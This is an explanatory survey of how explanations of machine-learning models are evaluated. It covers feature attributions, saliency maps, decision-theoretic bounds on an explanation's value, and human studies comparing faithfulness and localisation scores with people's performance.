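# Testing whether explanations of AI models help people debug them or make decisions

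## Explanations, their users and the ways of testing them

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A bank, for instance, might fit one to past loans and use it to predict which new applicants will default. Many models contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why an applicant got a high risk score. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, build methods that produce something a person can read, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a picture with the relevant region coloured in. Any such output is an explanation, and the model it explains is the base model.

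An engineer may want an explanation of a model to find a mistake in it, a regulator to learn whether it discriminates, and a doctor to decide whether to follow its advice. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps these people in two broad ways. They can compute whether it contains the information the task needs, which costs little, or they can give it to people and measure how well they do the task, which is slow and expensive. Much of the disagreement in the field is about how far the computed test can replace the test with people.

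### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is the feature attribution. A feature is one piece of the input, such as an applicant's income or a word in a review, and an attribution gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the model's output.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) obtains these numbers by trial. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. To explain the classification of a text, the program makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the base model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of words, g, to the base model's outputs, f, by minimising

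Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies that stay close to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the list short. In their opening example a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation gives "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the base model's average prediction and divides the distance to the actual prediction among the features:

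f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction and each other φ is one feature's share. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 30% for one applicant. SHAP might assign +15 points to low income, +10 to a short credit history and −5 to owning a home. Each share is based on how much the expected prediction changes when the feature's value becomes known. That change can depend on which other values are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. If two features had no effect alone but together raised the prediction by 20 points, each would get 10. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one such division meets three conditions: the average and the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to make that feature contribute more. Exact values are hard to compute, and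 approximations often assume that the features are independent.

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes one from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It measures how strongly the score for a class, such as "tiger cat", would change with each grid, adds up the grids using those strengths as weights, and keeps only the positive part. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat.

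Explanations can also be rules. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a short condition that is enough to fix the prediction almost regardless of the rest of the input. For example, its sentiment model predicts "positive" for at least 95% of the similar sentences the program generates that contain both "not" and "bad". The rule applies only to sentences that contain both words, whereas an attribution has no such clear limit, so a reader who sees a positive weight on "not" in "not bad" may wrongly carry it over to "not good".

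LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and Anchors all add an explanation to a finished model. A generalised additive model, or GAM, needs no addition, because people can read the model itself. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, give its form as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

In a generalized additive model (GAM), the expected outcome, after a fixed transformation g, is a constant plus one curve per feature. In one example, a model of whether adults have a high income, the curve for age climbs between 20 and 50. Plotting the curves can expose a misleading pattern in the data. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. A doctor who saw the asthma term in a GAM would know at once that something was wrong.

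Some methods explain by example. A classifier of skin lesions can show the three training images most similar to the new one, with their diagnoses, so that a dermatologist can judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. A counterfactual explanation describes an altered case that would get a different result, ideally with as little changed as possible. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. Wachter and colleagues intended such explanations for the person affected by the decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better one next time, and doesn't need to know how the model works internally to do so.

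Language models have brought two further kinds of explanation. A written rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, for example "The review is negative because the customer asked for a refund". It is easy to read but need not match the computation that produced the label. The other kind starts from the activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for each piece of text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each list from a handful of active features out of many thousands. They then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a name, which is an interpretation and can be wrong. For example, they might name a feature "medical dosage" if it is active on passages about drug doses, however the writer phrased them.

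### Three uses and what counts as success

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the properties of an explanation from the outcomes of using it, such as bugs identified or decisions improved. The properties that matter depend on the user, and the outcomes differ even more between users. An engineer looking for a fault may insist on faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the base model computes, while a lay person making a decision may give up some faithfulness for brevity.

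In debugging, an explanation succeeds if it helps someone find or repair a fault, not merely if it looks sensible to the engineer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on examples held back from training, but LIME's explanations gave weight to words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Selvaraju and colleagues went on to repair the fault they found. Their classifier of doctors and nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, and the training images showed mostly male doctors and female nurses. They added images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the model.

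An audit aims to report correctly on a property that the model's outputs do not plainly reveal, such as whether race affects a prediction. It succeeds if the report is correct, whether or not anyone changes the model afterwards. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues explain a model that predicts which released prisoners the police will arrest again. One of the rules for "re-arrested" applies to people who are male, black and unmarried, have one to five prior offences, and whose crime was not against property. They conclude that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

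Inferring a property from an attribution is not always safe, though. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, and many attribution methods will then mark age as important even though it is not associated with the disease. An auditor who saw a protected attribute marked this way could easily report discrimination for the wrong reason.

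In decision support, a person sees the model's prediction and makes the final choice. Success means better choices, not just more agreement with the model, which is sometimes wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers can use decision theory to calculate the most an explanation could contribute, which is the amount it would raise an ideal decision-maker's expected score.

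### Levels of evaluation

The usual vocabulary for tests of explanations comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three levels of test by how close they are to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation by having its intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a particular disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline by comparing the explanation's help with the help another person's explanation would have given. Such studies are expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, describes them as rare in its field.

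Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or work out what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation). Success on these proxy tasks matters only to the extent that it carries over to the task they replace.

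Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants and scores an explanation by a formal definition of quality, such as how few features it contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most suitable once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or the score. The survey of language-processing methods uses the term more narrowly, for how well an explanation reflects the model. Both versions give a task-free score, which is computed from the explanation and the base model without involving a user's task.

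The three levels leave out tests that have no participants but still check whether an explanation helps answer a real user's question. Such a test needs a question with a known right answer, and it yields a task-grounded objective measure. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) build one in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by training an algorithm on the information that a study participant would see. For a debugging task, they produce many base models, some of them trained on data in which missing ages were filled in with the average age. The algorithm receives each model's predictions and explanations and must classify the model as affected by this error or not. Its accuracy on new cases measures how much the explanations reveal about the error.

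This kind of measure belongs between the human-grounded and functionally-grounded levels, because it keeps the task but has an algorithm do it instead of people. The ordering is a little rough, because who does the task and what the researchers score are separate choices. For example, a study that asks lay people which of two explanations they prefer has human participants, but it is further from debugging than a test in which an algorithm has to detect a bug.

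### Two meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" can make those choices unclear because it has two meanings. It can mean that a computer calculates the score without any participants, or that the score compares an answer with the correct one instead of recording an opinion. Haufe and colleagues use the second meaning when they call for objective metrics of explanation performance, meaning tests against data where the correct explanation is known.

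A human study can be objective in the second sense. Selvaraju and colleagues gave online workers one task that was objective in this sense and one that was not. In the first, workers saw a visualisation for one of two objects in a photograph and named the object, and the researchers marked the answers right or wrong. In the other, workers compared explanations from two networks and rated which network seemed more reliable on a five-point scale. The researchers knew which network was more accurate, so they could check the average rating against a fact, but each worker's rating was still an impression. Conversely, a study in which a language model grades explanations for clarity has no human participants, but the grades are still opinions.

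The table sets out the options. A dash marks a combination with no common use.

| Who does the task | Score: a property of the explanation | Score: a task outcome | Score: a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Faithfulness, or number of features | Whether the explanation ranks a known fault first | — |
| An algorithm | — | Accuracy at detecting a data error, as in Chen and colleagues | — |
| A language model | Whether a rationale contradicts the model's output | Accuracy when it answers a participant's questions | A grade for clarity |
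| A lay person | Time needed to understand it | Accuracy at forward simulation | A choice of the better explanation |
| An expert | Overlap with the image region that the expert marks | Correct diagnoses, or bugs found | Trust, in a questionnaire |

A task-grounded objective measure is in the middle column of the first three rows and is objective in both senses. The human-subject studies that measure performance are in the lower two rows of the same column. They are the natural comparison for it because both can use the same question and score responses against the same answer.

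### Terms used in the experiments

In a control condition, participants do the same task without the explanation, so researchers can see what the explanation adds. In a between-subjects design, each participant works in only one condition, usually assigned at random. In a within-subjects design, each participant works in several, which cancels out differences in ability but lets practice in one condition affect performance in the next. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured result, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

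To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study of model advice has to show the control group the model's prediction too. If the control group works alone and the other group gets both the prediction and an explanation, any gain may come entirely from the prediction.

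## What an explanation is worth for a decision

An experiment can measure how much an explanation improves people's decisions, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing the largest possible improvement. A gain of two percentage points may be nearly everything the task allowed or a small part of it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to calculate this maximum. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve a particular decision.

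### The decision problem

The framework describes a decision by its state, actions, utility and signals. The state, s, is the fact that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The action, a, is the decision-maker's choice, here to lend or refuse. The utility, u(a, s), measures how good each action is in each state. The signals, v, are everything the decision-maker can see before choosing, which may include the applicant's data x, the base model's prediction ŷ and an explanation z. Researchers also need to know how often each combination of signals and state occurs, which they estimate from past cases with known outcomes.

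Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these frequencies and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With no signals, the reasoner knows only how common each state is and can do no better than take the same action every time. The expected score is

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E stands for the average over cases. With signals, the reasoner can choose a different action for each value of v, and the expected score becomes

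R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v] ]

The inner average is over cases that share the same signals, and the outer average is over all the values the signals can take. R(V) is the rational benchmark, the best expected score that any decision-maker could reach with the information given. It is usually below a perfect score, because two applicants with identical data can still have different outcomes.

For a small example, suppose that a model gives advice on yes-or-no questions and is right in 80% of cases. Its explanations sometimes contain something odd, which works as a warning. The warning appears on 75% of the wrong advice and 12.5% of the right advice. In 1,000 cases this gives:

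| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| No warning | 700 | 50 | 750 |

Here the state is whether the advice is right, the actions are to follow it or override it, and the utility is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without the explanation, the best policy is to always follow the advice, so R(∅) is 80%. With the explanation, the ideal reasoner overrides the advice whenever there is a warning, which corrects 150 mistakes but makes 100 right answers wrong. Accuracy rises to 85%, so the explanation can add at most 5 percentage points for someone who would otherwise follow all the advice.

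Suppose a person sees every warning but overrides the model on only a third of them, and cannot tell the justified warnings from the false ones. They correct about 50 mistakes and spoil about 33 right answers. This brings accuracy to about 81.7% and achieves only a third of the available gain.

A weaker warning may not improve decisions at all, even if it appears three times as often on wrong advice as on right advice. If it appeared on 25% of the right advice, 200 of the 350 warnings would be false, and a person who obeyed them all would fall to 75% accuracy. The ideal reasoner would ignore the warnings and stay at 80%.

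### What a perfect reasoner can learn

The person in this example sees the advice but not the data behind it. Proposition 1 in the paper by Guo and colleagues concerns a reader who has both. If a program computes an explanation from the input and the prediction, the explanation adds nothing to the rational benchmark for that reader:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because the reasoner can ignore the explanation. It cannot be larger either, because a reasoner without the explanation can work out from x and ŷ what it would be and use it in the same way. Some methods, including LIME, also use random draws, but these are unrelated to whether the applicant repays, so the reasoner could substitute others. Since the base model computes the prediction from the input, R(X, Ŷ) equals R(X).

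Economists call one signal a garbling of another if someone could produce the first from the second, perhaps by adding noise. Blackwell proved in 1951 that this holds exactly when the second signal is at least as useful as the first in every decision problem, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern proof. So Proposition 1 holds for any utility function, including those of a cautious doctor and a lender who wants to maximise profit.

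This depends on keeping the base model fixed, which suits decision support, where the unknown state is a fact about a patient or an applicant. In debugging and auditing, the unknown state is often a fact about the model, such as whether its training data had an error, and one input and its prediction are rarely enough to identify the model. An explanation computed from the model's internals may then contain information that even a perfect reasoner lacks, unless the reasoner also has the model and can compute the explanation from it.

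In decision support, then, an explanation can help only readers who don't get all the information they could from the data and the prediction themselves. Guo and colleagues describe several such readers. One misunderstands how the data relate to the outcome, and may find it easier to learn what a large SHAP value for income usually means than the effect of every combination of income, age and debt. Another understands the data but makes mistakes under time pressure. This reader can check whether the highlighted features should matter, and use that to decide how much to rely on the prediction.

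A reader who knows nothing about the task or the model's record has no basis for such a check, so the explanation would have to give information about the outcome directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that, without assumptions about what people already know of the task, explanations can improve their understanding of how the model decides, but not of what the right answer is or where the model goes wrong.

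Information theory explains precisely how redundant information can be useful. In Shannon's standard theory, processing a signal can never add information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines information relative to what a limited observer can compute, so computation can create it. For example, someone with unlimited computing power could work out two large primes from their product, but a person working by hand could not. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to synthetic training data, which appears to add no information under the standard theory.

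### Three values of an explanation

Because of Proposition 1, Guo and colleagues can define the theoretic value of an explanation without mentioning the explanation itself:

theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

This is how much the ideal reasoner gains from having the data on each case instead of only the overall frequencies. If this gain is small, the cases hardly differ in ways that matter for the decision, so an explanation can reveal little that would help.

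The human-complementary value takes account of what people already use. Let H be the decisions that people make without the explanation. Then

human-complementary value = R(H, X) − R(H)

Here the ideal reasoner starts with the people's decisions and improves them as far as the data allow. If people in the warning example already overrode the advice in the same 250 cases for other reasons, the warning would add nothing.

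An early version of the paper, from 2025, calculates both values for house prices in Ames, Iowa. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and exterior material reduced the ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points. For a reasoner who already had simulated human estimates, the reduction was only 9 points, because the estimates contained much of the same information. The researchers produced these estimates with a linear formula fitted to the same three features, so the example illustrates the calculation but provides no evidence about real estate agents.

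The behavioural value is the measured change in people's performance:

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

B is the average utility of the decisions people actually make. Estimating the difference requires an experiment whose control group sees everything except the explanation. In the warning example, people who would otherwise follow all the advice gain about 1.7 points if they override it on a third of the warnings.

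The behavioural value can be negative, for instance if people reject good advice because its explanation looks strange. It can also be larger than the theoretic value. Suppose people without the warning override a quarter of the advice at random, which leaves them at 65%. If the warning gets them to override exactly when the ideal reasoner would, they reach 85% and gain 20 points, although the theoretic value is only 5. The 85% benchmark still limits their final score, but they gain more than the ideal reasoner because they started well below the 80% they would have reached by always following the advice.

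### Using the values to plan and read experiments

Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the theoretic and human-complementary values before recruiting anyone. If either is small, the task is a poor test of an explanation, and researchers can skip the study. If both are large, researchers run the experiment and compare the behavioural value with the improvement that was possible. Guo and colleagues apply this method to earlier studies of deceptive reviews and review sentiment, and to a simulated audit of a language model.

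These calculations can rule out a task, but the theoretic value cannot show which explanation method is best. Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this value is a ceiling set by the task, so it is the same for every method. A reasoner who has the full input gains as little from SHAP as from a heat map of random numbers. To compare the two, researchers need a more limited reasoner. They could withhold the input, so that SHAP values can add information to the prediction, as in the house-price example. They could also train an algorithm on what a participant would see, as Chen and colleagues did, or test people.

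People can have much more information than they use. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, although they could have reached 65% by copying the predictions.

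The same researchers also tested whether a model's calculated human-complementary value predicts how much it improves people's estimates. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices alone and then again with a prediction from one of two almost equally accurate models. The first model used two features that the researchers had given meaningless labels. Participants could make little use of these features themselves, so this model's predictions should have added more to what they knew. The calculated values were 4.61 points of percentage error for the first model and 2.00 for the second. In the experiment, people reduced their error by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second. The order was as predicted, but the difference was about 0.3 points rather than the calculated 2.6, and the 95% intervals overlapped.

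The form of the explanation made a larger difference. With the first model, people who saw ordinary SHAP values reduced their error by 5.88 points, about the same as the 5.96 points for people who saw no explanation. People who saw a version that also highlighted the features where the model had information that people lacked reduced their error by 6.94 points. Guo, Wu and colleagues had to collect unaided estimates from other people beforehand to choose the highlights, and they had designed the task so that the model would have useful information that people lacked. They acknowledge that the result is a proof of concept, and it may not carry over to tasks that weren't designed this way.

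Another way to design explanations for people is to model their responses. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a model to recorded human decisions to predict what people will do after reading an explanation. It then trains a language model to write explanations that raise the predicted chance of a correct decision. The predicted chance stands in for the behavioural value, and training could exploit errors in the model of human decisions, so a convincing test would still need new participants.

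Experiments also have to give participants the same decision problem that researchers score them on. Hullman argues that participants need to know the possible states and actions, the scoring rule and how common each state is. Otherwise they may solve a different problem well and appear to have failed. In the warning example, someone who thinks that following wrong advice is much worse than overriding right advice will override more often than accuracy alone would justify. An experimenter who scores only accuracy would count this as misuse of the explanation.

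### The biopsy example and the problem of estimation

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and a fixed value c between 0 and 1 for no biopsy. The expected utility of a biopsy is then the probability of disease, so the ideal reasoner orders one whenever that probability is at least c. Without information about individual patients, the reasoner can either order a biopsy for everyone, with an expected utility equal to the overall rate of disease, or for no one, with a utility of c. The baseline R(∅) is the larger of the two. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend comparing the theoretic value with this baseline before testing an explanation on doctors, because an explanation whose value is small relative to the baseline could improve decisions only slightly.

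The data match the story only indirectly. They come from a large hospital collection of chest X-rays, where the disease is heart dysfunction and blood tests determine who had it. The collection doesn't record biopsy decisions like those in the story, so the researchers inferred them by applying a rule to findings in the radiologists' reports. A human-complementary value calculated from these data therefore reflects the information in the reports, and doctors who faced the actual choice might have used more or less of that information.

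X-rays also create a statistical problem because no two images are identical, so each value of the signal occurs only once in the data. A naive calculation would match every image with its one known outcome, which would make the ideal reasoner appear to be always right. To avoid this, Guo, Ustun and Hullman coarsen the signals by grouping similar ones and treating each group as a single value. With 1,000 images in 20 groups of 50, for example, the reasoner would know how common the disease is in each group but could not tell the images in a group apart.

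The calculation overfits to the outcomes in the data if there are too many groups, and loses useful differences if there are too few. The basic procedure splits the data into two parts, finds the best action for each group in one part, and measures how well those actions do in the other. If the score drops by more than a set tolerance, it halves the number of groups and tries again. For images and text, a model first turns each item into a shorter list of numbers, which makes similar items easier to find. In the biopsy example, the researchers tried between 10 and 100 groups and allowed a drop of 1%.

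The result is a benchmark for someone who sees only the groups. A radiologist who looks at the actual image may notice a difference between two patients in the same group, and could then beat the supposed upper limit. An explanation of the original image can also contain details that the grouping removed, so Proposition 1 no longer guarantees that the explanation is redundant. The paper's solution is to show study participants the coarsened signals too. That would make the comparison valid again, but it is hard to see how a doctor could make a realistic diagnosis from a group of X-rays.

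Guo, Wu and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities by training a predictor on the signals and outcomes, then choose the action that is best according to its predictions. This avoids fixed groups, but the benchmark depends on the predictor. They recommend testing the predictor on new data and checking that its probabilities match actual frequencies. They also compare results from linear regression, gradient boosting and neural networks.

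### When the assumptions fail

Each of these numbers depends on a utility function. The weaker warning described earlier had no value when all mistakes counted equally. If following wrong advice were three times as bad as overriding right advice, the same warning would reduce the average loss from 0.60 to 0.35. Changing c in the biopsy example could also change the theoretic value. When the right utility function is uncertain, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the analysis over a class of scoring rules. One signal may be more valuable than the others under every rule, but often the ranking will depend on the rule.

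Readers of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised several reasons for wanting an explanation that don't fit easily into any such class. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use an accurate tool that gives no reasons, so explanations could increase the use of good tools without improving any single decision. Another reader imagined a student who gets accurate advice that she would probably regret studying physics. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she may enrol out of indignation, and the benchmark would count this as a worse decision even though she has acted on her own values. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly, which her paper with Guo and Ustun leaves to future work.

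The framework also needs ground truth from past cases that resemble future ones. Blood tests can provide at least an approximate ground truth for heart dysfunction. An investor choosing an unusual start-up has no comparable record, because the investment is a bet that the future will differ from the past. The authors accept that prior data and a measurable utility may not be relevant to such decisions. Analyzing many scoring rules doesn't solve this, because they would all use the same unsuitable data.

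People may also have private information, meaning facts that are not in the data given to the base model. The theoretic value leaves these out, so Guo, Wu and colleagues add people's decisions to the signals when they calculate the human-complementary value. They say this assumes that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. The assumption fails if a piece of knowledge becomes useful only once people have the explanation.

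Suppose that the 100 patients with false warnings in the example are the only ones with a pacemaker, and that the doctor knows this but the model's data do not include it. Without warnings, the doctor has no reason to override the advice for any patient, since it is right for 700 of the 900 patients without a pacemaker. The doctor's decisions without warnings therefore do not reflect this knowledge, and a calculation based on them would put the limit with warnings at 85%. But the doctor can reach 95% by ignoring the false warnings and acting on the other 150.

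Richer records can reduce this problem. Radiologists' written reports, for example, can contain much more than a yes-or-no decision. In a demonstration with chest X-rays, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that these reports added information to the predictions of all five models they tried. But a radiologist who had no reason to think the pacemaker mattered might have left it out of the report as well.

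## Faithfulness and localisation scores compared with human results

Calculating an explanation's value for a decision requires a defined decision and data on its outcomes. Researchers who propose a new kind of saliency map usually report scores that are easier to obtain because they don't involve a task. Faithfulness scores measure how well the map matches the base model's behaviour, and localisation scores measure how well it matches a region that people have marked. Experiments have mostly found a weak relation between such scores and people's performance.

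### How the scores work

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two faithfulness scores, deletion and insertion. To calculate deletion, a program replaces an image's pixels with a constant colour, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important, and records the base model's probability for its original prediction as it does so. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good, because a quick fall in probability suggests that the map has found the pixels the prediction depends on.

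Suppose the probability of "goldfish" is 0.9 for the intact image and then 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. The area for each quarter is its width, 0.25, times the average of the probabilities at its two ends:

0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) ≈ 0.31

If another map of the same image gave 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, its score would be

0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.15) ≈ 0.54

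and the map with 0.31 would count as more faithful.

Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred image over a plain one because the classifier might mistake a sharp-edged oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. They didn't use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

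Localisation scores need an annotator to draw a box around the object. In the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a map scores a hit if its highest point is on the object, and its accuracy is the share of hits. Intersection over union, or IoU, uses the whole highlighted region:

IoU = area in both the region and the box / area in at least one of them

If the region covers 40 squares of a grid, the box covers 60 and they share 30, the IoU is 30/70, or about 0.43. For a related score, weakly supervised localisation, researchers draw a box around the highlighted region and count the map as correct if the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5.

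A map can score well on deletion but badly on localisation. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map highlights the road and gets a lower localisation score. Using localisation scores means assuming that the base model looks where a person would, but an engineer searching for a spurious signal can't assume that.

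### Whether deletion and insertion measure faithfulness

An image with a quarter of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured this effect with a network whose weights they had set by hand to count pixels of certain colours, so they knew which pixels were relevant. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with these pixels and again by each faithfulness score, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When unfamiliar colours produced erratic outputs, as they can in a trained network, it fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion.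 The exact figures may not apply to real classifiers, which are very different from a hand-built colour counter.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes another weakness of insertion. Because insertion starts far from any real image, it gives higher scores to maps that spread over a wide area and so restore more of the scene early on. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tended to favour broader maps and ranked methods differently from deletion. ROAR retrains the base model after each removal to try to avoid the problem of strange images, but the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that its rankings don't generally agree with those from insertion and deletion either.

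Some of this disagreement would remain even if every measurement were perfect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare two scores for explanations that select words from a text. Sufficiency measures whether the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether deleting them changes it. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to call it negative. An explanation that selects only "terrible" scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. Whether it is faithful depends on whether it is meant to give one adequate reason or all of them.

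### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether heat maps help people notice when an image classifier is wrong. They recruited 320 lay participants online. About half saw photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and the rest saw photographs of 120 dog breeds. For each of 30 test images, participants saw the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

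The researchers drew the images from three equal sets: images the model had labelled correctly, images it had labelled incorrectly, and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the model fail.

Each participant worked in one condition. The control group saw only the image, label and confidence. A second group also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score. A fourth group saw a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the base model. The last group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

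| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest training examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, nearest examples were better than Grad-CAM and the prominent-object map by statistically significant margins. The three heat maps did not differ significantly from one another, so Grad-CAM had no clear advantage over a map that did not use the base model. Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task and averaged 76.7% with nearest examples and 68.0% with Grad-CAM, though these groups had only six and five members, respectively.

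On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and nearest examples made people significantly less accurate than the control group. Both made people more willing to accept the model's label. On the unaltered photographs, participants who saw nearest examples caught 33% of the wrong labels, while the control group caught 42%.

This harm depends partly on the mix of images. Two-thirds of the labels in the study were wrong, so accepting too many labels lowered accuracy more than it usually would. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered dog photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the original collection. Nearest examples then gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 50%.

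The researchers tested the localisation scores on 150 correctly labelled images from each collection by correlating each heat map's score with the accuracy of the people who saw it. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

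These correlations may be low partly because of the study's design. Only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation, so the accuracy for a single map is very noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. All the labels in this analysis were also correct, so it could not measure whether a map helped people reject a wrong one. The analysis covered only localisation scores, so it gives no evidence about deletion.

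### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did compare deletion with human performance, using a form of forward simulation. Participants studied five images with the base model's predictions and, in most conditions, heat maps. They then predicted its output on seven new images without heat maps, so a map could not simply give away the answer. Each participant completed three such sessions. The measure of success after K examples is

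Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

The overall Utility score summarises the three sessions as an area under the curve, scaled so that 1 means no improvement.

The study recruited 1,150 people. After screening, about 240 remained for each of three datasets, or roughly 30 per condition. Six conditions used different attribution methods, one had no explanation, and a control used a map of visually striking regions made without using the base model. The control tested whether any heat map would help just by making people pay more attention. The control map did not help, with Utility between 0.94 and 1.02.

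In the first dataset, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM had a Utility of 1.34, so people who had trained with it were about a third more accurate than those who had trained without explanations. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, had a Utility of 1.22. SmoothGrad, which averages the effect of small pixel changes over noisy copies of the image, had a Utility of 1.20.

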